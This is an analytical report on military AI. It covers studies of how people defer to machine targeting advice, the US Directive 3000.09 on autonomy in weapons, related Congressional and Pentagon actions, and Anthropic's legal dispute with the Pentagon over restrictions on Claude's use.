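Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on military advice from machines, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024). They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only city dwellers.

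Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a set of visual features. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds, in which the aircraft was partly hidden. After they answered, an adviser gave an opinion and they could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct. Some rounds included no advice.

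Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too readily, and experts know more about when to check it.

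The curve fits that explanation, but the differences are modest, and the top end of the curve is based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also could not randomly assign people a background in AI, so something else about the experts may explain their caution.

Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when tossing a coin would give 2.5, and someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. People who did well in practice changed their answers less often. Those with a perfect score switched to follow the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

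### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do such a task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this claim. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

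The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, less than half the public's rate of 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

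Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. For the public, the two rates were almost the same. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the advice was right in only about half the rounds, so by this count people rejected roughly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figures probably include many who had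 already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The finding on automation bias is better supported, although its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets knew much more about AI and did better in practice, getting 77 per cent of answers right against the public's 52 per cent. Yet neither knowledge nor performance predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for which group people belonged to. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed it.

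### Simulated drone strikes with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference in two experiments. In one, 135 university students met a life-sized humanoid robot, in person or projected onto a screen. The other was conducted online with 423 American adults.

The participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they had answered and rated their confidence, the robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Before starting, they saw pictures of civilians,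 including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but not that it wasn't analysing the pictures. It disagreed with half of their answers, regardless of whether the answers were right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
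| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online adults did worse than chance after a disagreement because their first answers were usually right. A person who is right 65 per cent of the time and reverses every answer will be right only 35 per cent of the time. Across all trials, the drop in accuracy was about half as large, since people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed. The students' overall accuracy would have fallen from 72 to roughly 63 per cent.

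The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 65 per cent of disagreements even when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. People who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more. Participants were also more willing to change an answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests that they resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold off.

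Holbrook and colleagues call the results a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. That describes the outcome, but the participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was worthless. They never learned whether an answer had been right, and the robot disagreed with them only slightly more often than a competent one would have. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time and a robot 90 per cent, they will disagree in about 38 per cent of trials, or four or five out of 12. This robot disagreed in six. The researchers had also tuned the task to make people feel unsure, and average confidence in the first answer was only about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a machine that seems competent is reasonable in that position, even though it would kill people if the machine were faulty.

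### Israeli, Australian and American personnel

By contrast, the study with the largest military sample found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the study's three researchers, also describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians.

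This and the reports that Israeli officers approved names from Lavender in 20 seconds can both be true, although they seem contradictory. The officers in those reports said that superiors demanded more targets and that the army had allowed them to adopt the lists. Kahn and colleagues argue that if personnel follow procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with an operator's bias. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security post about the Israeli study, wondered whether people had been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

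Reluctance to approve a strike is not necessarily a mistake. To show that the personnel trusted the software too little, researchers would need to know how often its recommendations were right compared with those of the human officers. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in 2024 showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote gun with a mouse and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. They made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

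In one set of films, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera, that is, to shoot someone who posed no threat, than when he held a rifle. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce these errors. Ignoring a machine is dangerous when its advice could have prevented such a shooting. However, 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

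Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on a question with no correct answer. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would mean six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers would mean four million. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again.

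About half of the 30 returned to their original choice. The experiment had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of these changes may reflect second thoughts rather than persuasion. Still, the nearly equal rates for the two advisers suggest that the cadets responded more to the advice itself than to the fact that a machine gave it.

### When people defer

How much people could check for themselves explains much of the disagreement between these results. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture. Those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed it (about 49). An officer who receives a name and a score from Lavender without the supporting evidence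 is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

People accept more wrong advice from a machine that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. Years of good results can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an army improves its software, cutting its error rate from 10 per cent to 5, and reviewers respond by accepting 95 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 50. Wrong decisions fall only from 5 to 4.75 per cent of cases. A visible failure can have the opposite effect and make people reject a machine that still performs better than they do.

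### Which remedies work

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. The West Point comparison and the curve in the nine-country survey both fit the idea that people who understand AI use its advice better. Among survey participants with little confidence in their own ability, good use of the advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. A proper test would randomly assign some cadets to a course and compare them with the rest.

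Telling the public how reliable the adviser is had a small effect. In the nine-country survey, the description "extensive testing and training" raised the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points. A general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong. Holbrook's participants heard one and mostly deferred anyway, while the Australian cadets heard one and seem to have discarded good labels along with bad. Both experiments warned every participant, so they can't show how much difference the warning made.

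Showing people how confident a machine is about the case at hand is more useful than telling them its overall reliability. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 pilots in a flight simulator, using an automated aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Such a display helps only if the machine's confidence is accurate. A system working from an outdated record, like the one for the Minab school, could report high confidence and still be wrong.

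Explanations can make people trust software more, whether or not it deserves that trust. When the Israeli researchers gave participants more detail about the intelligence behind a recommendation, participants no longer trusted software and human officers differently. That would be an improvement if the software deserved as much trust as the officers. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

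Asking for the human's judgement first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the biases that weaken human oversight. People answered first in all of the aircraft and drone experiments and still deferred to the machine, so this step does not prevent deference on its own. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether the step reduced deference.

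Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, published in 2021 by Zana Buçinca and her co-authors, that did make such comparisons. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted less wrong advice than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also liked the more demanding designs less, as an army pressed for time probably would.

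Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding pauses at important decisions. They base their argument on earlier research and did not test these measures. Their paper is about AI agents in general, whose users can develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve.

### From a screen to combat

Short tasks on a screen are good for isolating causes. Because Horowitz and Kahn assigned the adviser's description at random, they could be fairly sure that it caused the difference in switching. Such tasks can also compare two display designs before anyone uses them in war. But figures from these experiments, such as 8 or 67 per cent, should not be treated as the error rate of a real targeting team.

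The experiments also differ from combat in ways that could skew the results in either direction. Real stakes might make people more careful, as the Israeli personnel were when a strike would harm many civilians, but fear and haste might make them less careful. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article on pilots who supervise drones, describes an imagined target list in which a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat could go unnoticed in the rush. No ethics committee would let a researcher reproduce the conditions faced by the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute to decide and believed that a missile was coming at them.

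The advice in the experiments was also wrong in about half of the ten or twelve decisions each participant made, far more often than it should be in a working system. A targeting officer may review dozens of mostly correct recommendations a day for months, and her attention is likely to fade over that time, which a 12-minute survey cannot measure.

The experiments did not test for errors in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could test only whether people follow bad recommendations, because participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but no flag appeared.

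Studies of more experienced officers have so far provided little evidence about their error rates. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which measured how much they trusted AI for strategic decisions rather than what they did with its advice. *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (Fletcher, 2025) describes a US Air Force exercise in which observers compared the assessments of experienced personnel with AI recommendations. The observers judged the two to be complementary, but this does not show how often the personnel would have caught a wrong recommendation.

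Armed forces could measure how often trained staff notice a machine's mistakes by adding known false targets to the lists they review during exercises. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices them.

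## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Engineers and officials decide in advance what an operator can see, how long she has to accept or reject a machine's advice, and whether she can stop an attack. For American weapons, Directive 3000.09 governs many of those decisions. The Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal policy rather than a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

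The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people often describe it in one of these ways. Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revision came out that it sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit the development of any particular one. The misunderstanding extends to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who in June 2026 cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive does not contain that phrase, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

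### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander who launches a drone into a valley because only enemy vehicles are likely to be there has exercised judgment, even though she never sees the target. Some flexibility makes sense, because a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts trucks need different kinds of supervision. But a standard this loose makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether a weapon meets it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the department was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

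The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive notes that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

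Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, these are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. Four classes of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from the rules on design and testing:

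- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects in a sudden or massed attack
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

If someone proposed the following weapons today, the rules would seem to work out like this:

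| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only a truck its operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx gun on a crewed ship, with a sailor able to stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against objects |
| Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode | Probably not | The same exemption applies |
| Sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself | Yes | It targets people |
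| Drone that searches a valley for launchers | Yes | It chooses from a class of targets |
| Sea mine | Outside the directive | The directive excludes mines |

The exemption for defence therefore probably covers Patriot, the type of weapon that killed three allied airmen in 2003, since an aircraft counts as an object even with a pilot inside. Patriot needs an automatic mode because operators lack the time to approve each shot, but that does not justify skipping a review years before the battle. A better reason for the exemption is that these defences have a long record of use, although Patriot's record includes faults that the army had seen in tests but not fixed.

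The 2023 revision mostly clarified the process. According to Breaking Defense, it lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits.

### The valley drone under review

Suppose a company offers the US Army the out-of-the-loop drone from the farming valley example, which spends up to an hour looking for rocket launchers in an area marked on a map.

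Officials first have to classify the drone. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group" that an operator can select, but a model of tank is not. "Any launcher in this valley" is also a type rather than a group, so the drone is autonomous. Nobody supervises it and it defends nothing, so no exemption applies. The company could avoid the senior review by selling a version that attacks only vehicles an operator has marked, but it would have to remove the autonomous mode, because a promise not to use it would not be enough.

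In the review before development, the three officials mainly examine plans. The army might argue that its commanders exercise judgment by choosing the valley, the hour, the target description and how closely a target must match it. The officials must also consider the risk to everything that is not a target, such as the family car or the cattle lorry with a pipe on its roof. The army might respond by having the drone break off whenever another vehicle comes within fifty metres. The drone also has to break off if jamming prevents it from confirming that it is still inside the box, because an operator cannot help it without a radio link. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

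The army must have test results by the time officials review the drone for fielding. Its testers should have tried the drone against decoys and against launchers hidden under hay. Crews must have training in the drone's limitations, engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail. Lawyers must have finished their own review. But the directive sets no minimum accuracy, so one group of officials could approve a drone that another would reject.

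If the officials approve the weapon for hunting launchers in open country, a unit that later wants it to attack "trucks" or search a town would need a new review, because the targets or surroundings would differ substantially. This requirement directly addresses the danger of a commander widening the target description on a laptop, but it works only if she recognises the change as substantial and reports it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the rules on human judgment and testing.

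The review procedure is demanding on paper, and most of its questions are good. But all the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often they reject a weapon.

The procedure depends on staff and testing. One of the reviewers' tasks is to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

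The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the directive requires monitoring of weapons after deployment, so the three uncertain answers are a bad sign.

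### Software that sends other weapons to a target

The directive applies only to weapons, which seems to exclude targeting software such as Maven. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. A requirement like the directive's rule on controls might have corrected that belief by making the software show users which checks it performed and which it left to them.

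CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands weapons and can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that assigned targets to a hundred drones would then need review even if each drone only flew where the program sent it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favours updating the definitions over replacing them. The CSIS wording would not clearly cover a tool like Maven as long as people approve its proposals, although the CSIS paper also says that the directive should apply to any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader version would protect civilians better, because people can also approve bad target lists.

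### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its account. A new chapter on the future says current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

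The doctrine is a significant change, even though this chapter does not authorise any weapon and the directive already allowed weapons that a person only supervises. The directive treats such supervision as a special case needing senior approval, while the doctrine presents it as the likely future of targeting in general. The doctrine also covers planning, so if software began to order strikes by ordinary aircraft while officers watched, the directive's senior review might never apply.

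On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable, lawful and under the chain of command. The memorandum, which does not use the phrase "human judgment", calls for "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that nobody can contact after launch would fail this test if correction must be possible during the attack, but could pass if fixing its software before the next mission is enough.

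By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an updated directive. The update may be late, or the department may have issued it without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version remains the latest one available to the public. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

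### The rules proposed in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons on 10 June, as part of its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the rules largely endorse the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons but would write the directive's review process into law. They keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, credit that provision to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

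The Senate draft is more useful where it lists what a weapon must have. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and it needs a way to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. The valley drone could satisfy the 2023 directive by breaking off on its own. It would have more trouble satisfying the Senate draft, because nobody can supervise it or take control after launch. Keeping records would also be difficult, since a drone with no radio link destroys its own computer when it hits the target.

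The committee also wants a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help engineers notice a fault before it kills someone. The draft forbids using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

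The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Congress had not settled the bill by November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting the policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time". If Congress drops the Senate rules, they may well return. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill on which most of the Senate text is based.

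### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that the last new command, for space, was created in 2019. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

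The Autonomous Warfare Command is still at the planning stage. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander and sets 1 October as the deadline for the command to begin operating. A new command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's draft bill included a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts that the final bill will include it. The memo says that without legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

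Despite the name, much of what the command buys may be drones that people fly. The budget figures also don't show how much the United States spends on weapons that choose their own targets. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that CSIS considers the best home for this work, began in late 2025 with $225 million. The administration then requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, some 240 times as much. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion for expanding drone production, presumably the same money, in a separate package that now appears stalled in Congress. Senate appropriators instead offered the group an additional $3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time funding will not be enough to make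 progress in areas such as drones.

No public document exempts the new command from Directive 3000.09. Problems in following the directive are more likely to come from the way the command works. Hegseth wants operators and engineers to adapt weapons together and quickly, as Ukrainians do, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. If a drone's recognition software changed every week, someone would have to decide each week whether the change was substantial enough to require a new review, and people under pressure to deliver would tend to decide that it wasn't.

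### Whether to loosen the rules

Supporters of faster approval point first to America's adversaries. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy must consider what adversaries will bring to battle. The CSIS paper argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every attack while the United States deliberates. The paper is inconsistent about Russia's progress, saying in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Its argument about staffing is stronger. A typical strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, so an army that wants to use thousands at once needs software to do more of the work.

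Slow approvals are a real complaint, but the best evidence of them concerns rules other than the directive. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to count delay as a risk, asked for legal reviews within ten days and required a signed explanation for every refusal. The obstacles described in the memo include radio frequencies, permission to connect to networks, and repeated safety checks. Many of these weapons would be exempt from the directive's senior review anyway because they are supervised defences. There seem to be no public figures on how long that review takes. If it takes years, more staff and a deadline could shorten it without dropping the questions about civilians and failures.

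The argument about the speed of combat has a similar weakness, because it is strongest for defence against missiles and drone swarms, which the directive already exempts. An army choosing when to send a drone into a valley usually has more time.

Soldiers have their own reason to keep the review, because a badly tested weapon may attack them. The Patriot shootdowns and the Gettysburg's shots at American jets happened with people at the controls. A force surrounded by thousands of its own cheap armed drones would have many more chances to make such mistakes, and a drone that misidentifies a friendly truck may have no pilot to stop it.

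The Pentagon has already cut most of the specialists who looked for civilians near a target, so a weaker weapons review would remove another safeguard for civilians. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. That is plausible, although cheap piloted drones could have the same effect because they also spare the attacker's soldiers.

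With looser rules, the United States could also lose allied cooperation and access to allied bases. Belgium, a NATO member, was among the governments that proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva, where the United States opposed binding rules. Allies that accept stricter limits may not want to host American weapons that violate those limits. After Norway joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the United States had to remove the mines it had stored there. This objection is the most speculative, since no treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet and allies that fear Russia may decide they want the weapons too.

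Asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This may accurately describe how the department uses AI now, but it leaves open which decisions count as critical, and it differs from the future practice described in the doctrine the official was defending. The 2023 directive does not require the department to keep to the official's description either, because it permits a commander to make her last decision at launch.

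## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do so.

### What Anthropic accepted and what it refused

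American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history, much of it based on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not dispute. By January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

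Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two exceptions publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The statement, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists operational planning among the military uses the company supported. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He thought that even these might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the necessary oversight did not exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

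In the farming valley, Anthropic's terms would therefore allow Claude to help an operator choose a truck to attack, but not to choose one for a drone that nobody can call back. The drone with a ten-second countdown and an abort button is harder to classify, because a person could still intervene. Anthropic accepted target lists that people approve. The exception would not have kept Claude out of the Maven system. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that the military relied heavily on Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign.

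Amodei's objection to surveillance is political rather than technical. He argued that some AI-driven surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability, but his statement includes no error rates or test results to support it.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

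Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

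The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Read loosely, however, launching a drone that nobody can call back could count as human involvement. Anthropic wanted the limits in the contract and said the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" towards that, according to Fortune (2026).

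More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated the company under two separate laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. As under secretary, Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve most autonomous weapons before development.

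Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning that having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war was a greater concern than a financial risk to one company.

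### Two rulings on two laws

Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law in question | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
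| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated its right to due process | Acceptable, because it could object afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. Lin found no sign that Anthropic planned sabotage. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that finding and no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But the court held that the broader law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it.

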